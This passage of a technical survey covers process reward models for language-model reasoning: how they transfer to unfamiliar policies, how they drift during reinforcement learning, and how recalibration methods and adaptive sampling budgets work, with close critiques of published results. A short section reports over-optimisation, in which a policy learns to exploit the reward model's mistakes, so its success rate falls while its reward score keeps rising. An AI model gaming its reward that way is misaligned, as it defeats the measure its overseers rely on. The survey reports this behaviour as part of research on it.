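| InternVL2-2B | No | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 | 13% |
| InternVL2-8B | No | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 | 7% |

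Starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern. Qwen2VL-2B and InternVL2-2B start within 0.1 points of each other, but the Qwen model gains 3.8 points more. Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5VL-3B and InternVL2-8B all start near 54 and gain 8.6, 6.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

Whether a model's solutions were in the training data doesn't explain which models the PRM helped most either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied part of the data, yet the PRM removed a smaller share of its errors than of Qwen2VL-2B's. The two Qwen2 models benefited most, and Hu's team built the PRM from a Qwen2 model, so similarity to that model may matter more than being in the training data.

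Hu's team attributes the smaller InternVL gains to an unfamiliar output style. Another possible cause is that the InternVL models propose good next steps less often, so the PRM has fewer to choose from. The paper doesn't report how often at least one of several samples is correct, which would help to separate the two explanations.

Experiments on mathematics give a similar picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, trained PRMs on data from two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model fine-tuned on MetaMath and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Their labels lie between soft and hard ones. If the completer's success probability is $p$, the label is

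$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\bigl(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\bigr).$$

The formula approaches the soft label $p$ as $\eta$ approaches zero, and a hard label as $\eta$ becomes very large. With $p = 0.3$, the label is 0.54 for $\eta = 2$ and 0.88 for $\eta = 10$, the two values used. The formula inflates the success probability but keeps prefixes in the same order. A label that forecasts success less accurately can therefore be at least as good for ranking. In best-of-64 on MATH500, with the Mistral model as policy, the formula's labels gave 41.3 per cent accuracy, against 39.7 for soft labels.

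They then applied the PRMs to two stronger policies that had supplied no training data. The table shows their best-of-64 results on MATH500.

| Policy | Source of PRM's data | Single attempt | Best of 64 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same model | 29.4 | 41.3 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same model | 42.8 | 53.5 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0 | 57.0 | 12% |
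| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 70.4 | 12% |

The PRMs still helped, but less. Zhang's team suggests that a PRM trained on a weak model gives low scores to steps from which that model would fail, even if a stronger model could continue correctly. This is the negative completion gap of the earlier theory, and it can affect the ranking of finished solutions here because the team ranked them by their lowest step score.

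The policy's strength could also explain the drop. A strong policy's remaining errors are concentrated on problems it rarely solves, where there may be no correct solution to select. The benefit shrinks in a similar way in the best results Liu, Gao and colleagues found for each policy on MATH500. PRM-guided methods removed 55 per cent of the errors that the smallest Qwen2.5 policy made under majority voting, but only 28 and 36 per cent for the two largest.

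In those results, majority voting gives 66.4 per cent accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 68.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best PRM-guided method raises these to 80.6 and 85.6, removing 42 per cent of the Llama model's errors and 54 per cent of the Qwen model's. The strongest PRMs in the study were built from Qwen models, so the Qwen model's larger gain may be another small family advantage. However, the team seems to have chosen the methods using results on the same benchmark, which makes all of these gains somewhat larger than they would be on new questions.

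Most of the evidence that PRMs can still rank unfamiliar models' solutions comes from comparing the solutions a PRM picks with a single attempt. Picking a sampled solution at random would, on average, be as accurate as a single attempt, so a gain over that baseline shows that the PRM ranks better than chance, but not that it is worth using. Majority voting, which doesn't need a PRM, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.8 to 66.4 per cent. Neither Hu's team nor Zhang's reports a majority-voting result for the unfamiliar models, so some of their gains could be smaller than voting would have produced.

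### Models that check each step

GenPRM, developed by Zhao and colleagues, writes out an analysis of each step and runs code to check it before giving a score. Its training solutions came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a Qwen2.5-Math model completed them. The team reports that GenPRM also generalised well to best-of-N selection among solutions from Google's Gemma-3-12b on four mathematics benchmarks.

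Policy models also revised their own solutions using GenPRM's written comments. After three rounds, average accuracy rose from 48.9 to 55.4 per cent for Gemma-3-12b and from 42.4 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemma, the unfamiliar model, gained slightly more than Qwen, which had written the training solutions. GenPRM evidently found faults that helped another developer's model improve its work, though Gemma may simply be better at using criticism, and the test measured revision rather than ranking.

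In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to turn correct steps into plausible wrong ones and another copy, the PRM, to detect them. They determined whether each altered step was wrong by automatically comparing it with a reference solution, so the labels didn't depend on any model's ability to finish the problem.

They used the resulting 8-billion-parameter PRM to guide four larger policies from OpenAI and Google. Averaging their five mathematics benchmarks equally gives these accuracies:

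| Policy | Majority vote of 5 | Policy judging its own work | PRM trained on tree-search data | Adversarially trained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.1 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.9 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4 | 45.3 | 51.0 | 52.9 |

Both PRMs beat majority voting on every policy, although they chose among up to five samples at each step, while the vote used only five complete solutions. For the larger models, the policy's judgement of its own work is a harder baseline to beat than majority voting. The adversarially trained PRM beat it by 2.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.1 for Gemma-3-27B. A small PRM can therefore still help a much larger, unfamiliar policy, though the gain is sometimes small.

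A PRM that checks steps judges whether each step is correct instead of predicting whether the policy will reach the right answer, which removes one source of ranking error on an unfamiliar policy's work. It can still give a high score to a correct step from which the policy can't finish the solution. In the opening example, prefixes A and B might both be free of errors, in which case even a perfect step checker would have no basis for ranking B higher.

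### When the policy changes during training

Reinforcement learning creates the same problem over time, because each update changes the policy that the PRM is scoring.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, studied this with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, Choudhury collected 10,000 rollouts from the current policy, trained a PRM on them with soft labels, and used that PRM to train the next policy. At test time, the PRM could also choose the best of 16 proposed actions at each turn.

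| Policy | PRM's training rollouts | Success alone | Success with best of 16 | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Policy 0 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 9% |
| 1 | Policy 0 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 10.4 | 40% |
| 2 | Policy 1 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 21% |
| 3 | Policy 2 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 2.9 | 24% |

Choudhury reports that extra samples help later policies less, and attributes this to limited room for improvement and to over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes. But the gains in the table don't decline steadily. The largest came when the PRM was one round out of date, and the smallest share of failures removed came from the only matched pair. Over 134 test games, the gains amount to 4, 14, 4 and 4 additional successes, which are too few to support a trend in either direction.

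The clearest sign of a problem came during training, when the policy's success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent after about 400 steps while the average score from a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts kept rising. Choudhury suggests that the policy may have moved too far from the one that supplied the rollouts, or that there may have been too few rollouts to begin with. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together.

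An outdated PRM can be useful for choosing among a policy's actions but unsafe to train against for long. Best-of-16 only selects from actions the policy already generates. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to generate more of whatever scores well, including mistakes the PRM does not detect.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive a formula that makes the cost of such mistakes clear. Suppose a PRM simply accepts or rejects finished solutions. It accepts every correct one and a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability $p$, best-of-N accuracy with very many samples approaches

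$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit is 0.88. Suppose training then raises the policy's accuracy to 0.7, but the PRM misses most of the remaining errors, so that $\alpha$ is 0.8. The limit falls to 0.74, even though the policy has improved. In their analysis, if the PRM never accepts a wrong solution, rejecting some correct ones doesn't lower the limit and only increases the number of samples the system needs.

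PRISM aims to make a process reward model (PRM) accept fewer incorrect steps. The researchers trained a PRM on pairs of correct and incorrect next steps from PRM800K to score the correct one higher. They made harder pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as wrong because it came too early. On PRMBench, the share of incorrect steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69 to 47 per cent, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4 to 13 per cent. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not train the PRM to be calibrated for any policy.

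PRISM calls this training "policy-aware", meaning that it judges a PRM by its effect on search and reinforcement learning. The PRM doesn't take the policy as an input and isn't retrained as the policy changes. In a reinforcement learning test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with PRISM reached 42.5 per cent on GSM8K, against 31.2 with the original Qwen PRM. It also scored higher on MATH500 (15.8 against 14.2) but slightly lower on two other benchmarks. These results suggest that a PRM with fewer wrong acceptances is a better training signal, but the experiment doesn't test whether the PRM keeps up with a changing policy.

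PRISM also improved best-of-N for Llama-3.2-3B, which the team counts as an unfamiliar policy, by more than it did for the Qwen policy. The test used only 100 MATH500 questions, so an accuracy of 60 per cent would have a standard error of about five points. Neither policy wrote the solutions in PRM800K, although the PRM that the team started from had already been trained on Qwen solutions.

### Training on several models, or on the current one

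Adding solutions from several generators to the training data should reduce errors caused by unfamiliar writing. But if the same completer labels all of them, the PRM will still rank prefixes by that completer's chance of reaching the correct answer, so it will still rank A above B in the opening example.

Adding rollouts from the policy can reverse this ranking. Suppose half the labels for A and B come from the completer and half from the policy, and the text doesn't reveal which. The average labels are then 0.575 for A and 0.725 for B, so a well-fitted PRM puts B first. It does so whenever more than 20 per cent of the labels come from the policy. The PRM now ranks the prefixes wrongly for the completer, but this lowers the completer's success probability by only 0.10, whereas the original order lowered the policy's by 0.40. Here, mixing the data favours the model for which the choice matters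 more. With other numbers, mixing could make the ranking worse for the policy that a developer cares about.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues gives a little evidence on mixing training data from different policies. Adding Qwen2.5-VL-7B's data to Qwen2-VL-7B's changed the average by only 0.1 points, so it neither visibly helped nor harmed the policy that was already covered. They agree that more varied policies would make a PRM less dependent on any one of them, but chose not to add more because developers usually want to improve one particular policy.

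For a single policy, fresh rollouts are the more direct fix, because they provide both the policy's own writing and its success rates. They also take a lot of compute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled about 1.5 million steps for each of their two models, with 16 continuations per step, or about 24 million continuations per model. A dataset of that size would require a similar amount of compute for each new policy.

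During reinforcement learning, the new data also goes out of date. Choudhury retrained the PRM after each round and penalised the policy for moving far from its previous version, so that the PRM's data stayed relevant for longer. After the success rate had levelled off, retraining let it rise from 73.9 to 85.8 per cent in the second round. Juneja and colleagues kept mistakes from earlier versions of their generator in the training data, so that the PRM would still catch old errors as it learned to catch new ones.

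## Refitting a process reward model's scores to a new policy

Retraining a PRM on a new policy's rollouts can take tens of millions of continuations. Recalibration keeps the trained PRM and only corrects its scores, so it needs far fewer rollouts, though they must still come from the new policy.

### Measuring the new policy's success rates

Park and colleagues collect the data in four steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers. They picked 500 at random from MATH's training set.
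2. Have the policy write eight solutions to each question, at the temperature it will use later.
3. Cut each solution into prefixes and have the policy continue every prefix eight times.
4. Record the share of correct continuations next to the PRM's score for the same prefix.

They then fit a correction that brings the scores closer to the measured success rates.

If solutions have ten steps, this takes 500 × 8 × 10 × 8 = 320,000 completions for one policy. With the 20 or more steps typical of Park's experiments, the number at least doubles. But in the ten-step case, the average completion contains only 4.5 steps, so the policy produces about as much text as in 144,000 full solutions.

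The resulting 40,000 prefixes are less informative than 40,000 independent ones would be, because 80 come from each question. If a question is hard for the policy, most of its 80 prefixes will have low success rates. Using 1,000 questions with four solutions each would probably give a better fit for the same compute.

Each policy generally needs its own fit, because one set of scores can't match two different average success rates. So Ma and colleagues ran a separate fit for every combination of six policies and three PRMs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from November 2026, reports that the only known calibrated PRMs are each fitted to one policy.

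Two policies with similar success rates on the same prefixes could share a fit. Neither Park's team nor Ma's tested one policy's fit on another, so it is unclear how different two policies can be before a shared fit fails. A new prompt or a tighter token limit can also require a new fit.

### Fitting one curve to the scores

The three standard methods all fit a curve that converts each old score into a new one. Temperature scaling is the simplest. A PRM usually computes two numbers, $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$, and turns their difference into a score. Temperature scaling divides the difference by a constant $T$ first:

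$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{good}} - \ell_{\text{bad}})/T}}.$$

This $T$ is separate from the policy's sampling temperature. A value above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With $T = 3$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73. But no value of $T$ can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so the method can't correct a score of 0.95 on a prefix from which the policy almost never succeeds.

Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls as the old score rises. It sorts the prefixes by score, and wherever a higher score goes with a lower success rate, it merges the neighbouring prefixes and gives them their average success rate. If prefixes scored 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have success rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the middle two are out of order, so both get 0.4. The new scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

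Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and replaces every score in an interval with that interval's average success rate. Unlike the other two methods, it can reverse the order of two scores if the higher interval has the lower success rate.

All three methods give prefixes with the same old score the same new score. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a group of prefixes, 90 per cent of them from easy questions and 10 per cent from hard ones. The policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time from the easy ones and 10 per cent from the hard ones. The best single replacement for 0.9 is the average, 0.73. This new score is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, although it is 0.63 too high for the prefixes from hard questions. On an exam with only hard questions, it would be 0.63 too high for every such prefix.

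Park and colleagues found that standard calibration methods often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, where most scores were too high, but typically failed on AIME. They say these methods work only when a PRM consistently overestimates or consistently underestimates. That condition is too strict for isotonic regression and histogram binning, which can lower high scores and raise low ones. These two methods fail when the error depends on something other than the score, such as the difficulty of the question.

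Qiao and colleagues tested the same methods on problems that combine text and images, with InternVL3-8B as the policy. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Brier score was 0.260 after temperature scaling, 0.237 after isotonic regression and 0.279 after histogram binning. A similar PRM without refitting scored 0.209, so refitting with these methods probably made the forecasts worse, although the comparison is slightly uneven because that PRM had 25 per cent more training data. The team fitted the calibration curves on the PRM's usual mix of problems and tested them on other benchmarks, so a change in difficulty could explain the poor results.

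### Quantile regression

Park's team instead retrained a small part of the PRM, so that the correction could depend on the question and the reasoning as well as the old score. They also wanted a cautious forecast that the policy's true success probability would rarely fall below, so the refitted PRM predicts three quantiles. Success rates fall below the 10% quantile on a tenth of similar prefixes and exceed the 90% quantile on another tenth. The 50% quantile is the median.

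Write $\hat{r}$ for the prediction of the quantile at level $\beta$ and $\tilde{p}$ for the measured success rate. The training loss for that quantile is

$$L_\beta = \beta \max(0,\, \tilde{p} - \hat{r}) + (1-\beta) \max(0,\, \hat{r} - \tilde{p}),$$

and the full loss is the average over the three levels. At $\beta = 0.1$, a prediction that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low costs only 0.02. Training therefore pushes the prediction down, but not all the way to zero. Let $F$ be the share of similar prefixes whose success rate is below the prediction. Raising the prediction slightly adds to the loss at a rate of $1-\beta$ on those prefixes and reduces it at a rate of $\beta$ on the rest. The two effects balance when $(1-\beta)F = \beta(1-F)$, which gives $F = \beta$.

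Sampling noise makes the lowest output lower than it needs to be. Suppose the policy's true success probability is 0.5 on every prefix of a certain kind. The true 10% quantile is then 0.5, but success rates measured from eight rollouts vary, and their 10% quantile is 0.25. More rollouts per prefix would narrow the difference.

The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the PRM's weights and adds a trainable correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 2, so correcting a square matrix with 3,584 rows takes 14,336 adjustable numbers instead of 12.8 million. Park's team applied LoRA to the output layer and to two kinds of matrix in every fourth layer. Before training, all three outputs equal the PRM's original score. Because the original weights remain available, a developer can rank solutions with the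 old score and forecast success with the new one.

### Errors before and after the refit

The table gives the errors on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using the median output as the new score.

| Policy | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.237 | 0.152 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.141 |
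| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.086 |

Refitting lowers the Brier score by 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B but by less than 20 per cent for the two Qwen2.5 models. Park and colleagues describe the remaining errors as roughly centred on zero, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B, overestimation still accounts for 84 per cent of the squared error.

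Using the median may be part of the reason. If the policy always succeeds from seven of ten prefixes that are indistinguishable to the PRM, and never succeeds from the other three, the median success rate is 1 but the average is 0.7. Predicting the median would then overestimate success by 0.3 on average. A calibrated forecast would match the average, which also minimises the Brier score.

On AIME the improvement looks much larger, with Brier scores falling from between 0.19 and 0.41 before the refit to between 0.003 and 0.078 after it. But these policies solve so few AIME problems that a program that always predicted a 0% chance of success would also do well. Its ECE would equal the policy's average success rate, which the last column below approximates with accuracy on a single attempt.

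| Policy | Brier after refit | ECE after refit | ECE of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.041 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.141 |

The refitted PRM has a clearly lower ECE than the program only for R1-Qwen-7B. Its ECE is clearly higher for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other four results differ by 0.01 or less. The program's Brier score can't be higher than its ECE, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, the program's Brier score is therefore at most about 0.027, which is lower than the refitted PRM's 0.041. For most of the other policies, the published figures aren't enough to determine which has the lower Brier score.

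The refitted PRM gives reasonable scores on MATH500 and low ones on AIME, although the fit included no AIME problems. This is more useful than always giving 0, which would be a terrible forecast on MATH500, where Qwen-2.5-7B succeeds 80 per cent of the time. There is much less evidence that its scores show which AIME problems a policy is likely to solve. When every score range counts equally, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME falls from 0.46 to 0.40 after the refit, so the few high scores that remain are still far too high.

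### The conformal guarantee

Park's team also uses conformal prediction to prove a guarantee for the lowest (10%) output. The developer sets aside some of the calibration prefixes before fitting, then checks how far the 10% output exceeds the measured success rate on them. If the excess is no more than 0.15 on 90 per cent of these prefixes, the developer subtracts 0.15 from every future 10% output. After a small adjustment for the number of prefixes set aside, there is at least a 90 per cent probability that the success rate on a new prefix will be no lower than the reduced output.

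This holds no matter how poor the fit is. A bad fit only makes the subtraction larger, which can lower the bound to zero, where it is always true but useless.

The published theorem leaves the output unchanged but allows a higher failure rate. The success rate may fall below the 10% output more than 10% of the time, and the held-out prefixes give an estimate of how often this will happen.

The guarantee holds on average over prefixes, so it can fail badly on one kind of question. If a fifth of the questions are hard, a bound that holds for all the easy questions and half of the hard ones still holds 90 per cent of the time.

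The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that nothing would distinguish the new case if someone shuffled it in among the old ones. A new policy breaks this assumption because its success rates come from a different model. A harder set of problems breaks it too. On an exam made up only of the hard questions in the example, the bound would be wrong half the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Park's AIME results, which rely on a fit to MATH problems. Even with the same policy and the same source of problems, the 80 prefixes from one question resemble each other more than they resemble a prefix from a new question, so strictly the guarantee would need something like one prefix per question.

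### Conditional optimal transport

A PRM refitted to the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles can't supply the 25% quantile without further training. Separately fitted quantiles can also cross, so that the 60% output is below the 50% output, which is impossible for real quantiles. In May 2026, Ma and colleagues published a method that avoids both problems.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as short a distance as possible. When the values lie on a line and the goal is to minimize the total squared distance, the best map keeps them in order. If the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the map sends 0.1 to the target's 10% quantile, 0.25 to its 25% quantile, and so on, so it gives every quantile of the target.

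The method is called conditional because the map depends on the prefix. A neural network takes the PRM's internal activations $h$ for that prefix and a starting value $x$, and computes a function $g(x, h)$ that is convex (curved upwards) in $x$. The map is the slope of that function:

$$T(x, h) = \frac{\partial g(x, h)}{\partial x}.$$

The slope of a convex function never falls as $x$ rises, so the quantiles can't cross. A second network helps train the first, and the PRM itself doesn't change.

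The table shows the average change in Brier score across the six policies, compared with the unrefitted PRM. Negative values are improvements.

| PRM | Benchmark | Optimal transport | Quantile-regression baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH500 | −43.6% | −24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | −65.9% | −46.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | MATH500 | −18.0% | −21.4% |
| ReasonEval-7B | AIME | −43.8% | −36.3% |
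| Math-Shepherd | MATH500 | −5.8% | +15.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | AIME | +52.2% | +62.4% |

The baseline is simpler than Park's procedure because it trains only one linear layer on stored activations to predict 11 quantiles, whereas Park's team also adjusted layers inside the PRM. Ma's team also used the median as the baseline's forecast but the average over all quantiles for optimal transport. The average tends to get a better Brier score, so this choice could account for some of the difference. The results don't show whether optimal transport would beat Park's full procedure.

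The MATH500 figures also partly measure performance on the training data. Ma's team used 80 per cent of those questions to fit the map and apparently used the rest to decide when to stop training. They chose settings separately for each policy and ran only one fit for each combination of policy and PRM, so the size of the random variation is unknown.

The AIME figures do come from new questions, but always predicting a success probability of 0 would have given a lower ECE. With the Qwen PRM, ECE after optimal transport ranges from 0.088 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.423 for R1-Qwen-7B. Always predicting 0 gives an ECE equal to the policy's average success rate. The two teams used the same policies and the same released rollouts, so these rates should be close to those in the AIME table above, which range from 0.004 to 0.141. For all six policies, the success rate is lower than the refitted PRM's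 ECE. The 65.9 per cent improvement is large mainly because the original scores were inflated.

The refit sometimes made the scores worse. ReasonEval's Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 0.143 to 0.216 on MATH500 and from 0.453 to 0.547 on AIME. Ma and colleagues say that a refit can't recover useful forecasts from a PRM whose signals are unreliable, and that results are sensitive to changes in the problems.

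Math-Shepherd's results for the R1 models show that refitting on one set of problems can worsen calibration on another. On MATH500, this PRM mostly underestimates the R1 models' chances of success, so a refit on MATH problems raises their scores. The models succeed much less often on the harder AIME problems, where raising the scores adds to the error. For R1-Llama-8B on AIME, the refit increases ECE from 0.220 to 0.544.

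### PRMs that output their own uncertainty

BetaPRM (Li et al., May 2026) and BayesianPRM (Qiao et al., October 2026) build uncertainty into the original training instead of adding a correction afterwards. Both were trained on VisualPRM400K, a dataset of image-and-text problems. InternVL2.5 models generated its labels, using 16 rollouts per prefix.

BetaPRM is the PRM described earlier that outputs a mean $m$ and a concentration $\kappa$. An ordinary PRM would treat 12 successes in 16 rollouts as a target of exactly 0.75. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count likely. If its outputs are right, the share of successes in $N$ rollouts should vary from one similar prefix to another with a standard deviation of

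$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N} \cdot \frac{\kappa + N}{\kappa + 1}}.$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $N = 16$, the standard deviation of the observed share is 0.13 when $\kappa$ is 200 and 0.25 when $\kappa$ is 4. Training lowers $\kappa$ when measured success varies more than sampling noise would explain, and an extra term penalizes a high $\kappa$ when $m$ is far from the observed share.

In Li's experiments, BetaPRM improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary PRM, but all the candidate solutions came from InternVL2.5-8B, which belongs to the same series as the completers. The experiments therefore didn't test a change of policy, and the paper doesn't report calibration error.

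Qiao's team tested both PRMs on policies other than the completers, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each policy wrote and continued about 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks, and the table gives the average errors.

| PRM | InternVL3-8B Brier | InternVL3-8B ECE | Qwen3-VL-8B Brier | Qwen3-VL-8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 0.209 | 0.257 | 0.249 | 0.226 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.251 |
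| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.158 |

BetaPRM was slightly worse calibrated than the ordinary PRM on both policies. That is unsurprising, since $\kappa$ describes only the completers' success.

BayesianPRM has 20 output heads, which are small networks that each compute a score from the same internal activations. Every head includes a fixed random component that keeps its scores different from the others'. A further network, trained on separate data, estimates how much weight $a_m$ each head deserves on a given prefix. The PRM then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores $r_m$:

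$$w_m \propto a_m\, e^{-r_m/0.05}.$$

Suppose three heads start with equal weights and give scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The shift gives the lowest-scoring head 98 per cent of the weight, and the final score is 0.604 instead of the plain average of 0.767. If the heads give 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, the final score is 0.889, close to the plain average of 0.890.

The size of BayesianPRM's correction depends on how much its heads' predictions differ, not on the completion gap. All the heads learned from the completers' success rates, so on a familiar kind of prefix they could all predict 0.9, and BayesianPRM would output about 0.9 even for a policy that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The correction helps most when an unfamiliar problem makes the heads' predictions differ, which is also when an ordinary PRM is likely to overestimate.

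The two policies in this test are newer than the completers and may be at least as strong. If they are, much of the overestimation that BayesianPRM removed came from unfamiliar problems rather than from the change of policy.

Rollouts from the policy improved the results further. In a separate comparison, Qiao's team relabelled a fifth of the dataset with rollouts from InternVL3-8B and used them to train the network that weights the heads. BayesianPRM's average ECE for that policy fell from 0.186 to 0.126. Quantile regression with the same new labels reached 0.187, about the same as BayesianPRM without them. The result looks strong, but the team seems to have chosen the strength of BayesianPRM's downward shift by comparing accuracy on the same four benchmarks. The dataset has about 3.2 million labelled steps, so relabelling a fifth of them with 16 rollouts each would take about 10 million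 rollouts, far more than Park's procedure needs.

### Why a judge of finished answers is easier to calibrate

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by contrast, a correction fitted on some models' answers also worked for another model. The company FuturixAI built a judge that reads a problem and a finished answer and gives a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. The judge answers the question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and averages the results to cancel any preference for the first or last option. It then applies a curve with two fitted constants:

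$$r = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\bigr),$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. This is temperature scaling with an added shift $b$, which lets the curve move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

FuturixAI needed only 1,024 labelled answers from other models to fit the two constants. With those constants frozen, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 (reported earlier) on answers that a new policy, Qwen3-1.7B, generated during reinforcement learning.

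A single fixed curve was enough here because finished answers have no completion gap. The labels also took much less compute than rollouts, since each one only required comparing the finished answer with the known answer.

The policy's accuracy can still affect calibration. Suppose a judge gives a high score to 80 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the policy is right 70 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of the high-scoring answers are correct. If another policy makes similar mistakes but is right only 20 per cent of the time, the share falls to 67 per cent. FuturixAI found a similar effect when it trained the policy on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17 per cent of the answers were correct.

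## What inflated scores do to sampling budgets

Best-of-N usually draws the same number of samples for every question. Park and colleagues propose instance-adaptive scaling (IAS), which sets the number from the policy's estimated chance of success, so that easy questions get few samples and hard ones get many. IAS depends on the scores' values as well as their ranking, so an inflated score leads to too few samples.

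### From a score to a number of samples

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$, the same formula as for the average hard label. Setting this equal to $C$, the chance of at least one correct answer that the developer wants, gives

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. For $C = 0.99$:

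| Success probability | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 90 |

In the earlier example of two PRMs on one prefix, the hard-label PRM gave a score of 0.95 where the policy's success probability was 0.10. With that score, the rule gives 2 samples instead of the 44 needed at the true probability. The chance that at least one of the 2 samples is correct is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 per cent.

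Hard labels shrink the budget by a fixed factor. A PRM that has perfectly learned any-success labels from eight rollouts gives the score $s = 1-(1-p)^8$. Then $\log(1-s) = 8\log(1-p)$, so the rule gives exactly one-eighth of the samples needed, before rounding. The chance of at least one correct answer falls from 0.99 to $1-0.01^{1/8}$, or 0.44, whatever the value of $p$. With labels from 16 rollouts, it falls to 0.25. The chance falls this far even when the policy is the completer, and it is lower for a weaker policy.

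### Best-of-64 on MATH500

Park and colleagues tested the rule with $C = 0.99$ and a maximum of 64 samples. They set the budget from the PRM's score on the bare question, using either the original score or the refitted PRM's cautious 10% output. The original PRM then picked the best sample in both cases, so only the budget differed. These are the accuracies with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B:

| Policy | One attempt | All 64 samples | Budget from original score | Budget from refitted score | Refitted budget, share of 64 |
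|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.226 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.462 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.466 | 0.644 | 0.467 | 0.622 | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.697 | 0.766 | 0.697 | 0.754 | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.837 | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.673 | 0.824 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.857 | 31% |

With the original scores, every policy's budget was only about one sample per question (1.6 per cent of the maximum), so accuracy fell to that of a single attempt. After refitting, the budgets differed between policies, and the policies kept between 68 and 95 per cent of the accuracy gain from drawing all 64 samples.

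Raising $C$ can't compensate for the inflation in the original scores. At a score of 0.99, drawing 64 samples would require a failure probability, $1-C$, of about $10^{-128}$. Ma and colleagues tried values of $C$ from 0.5 to 0.999 with all three PRMs. With the original scores, the budget stayed in a narrow range and accuracy hardly changed, whereas a higher $C$ produced larger budgets and better accuracy with their refitted scores.

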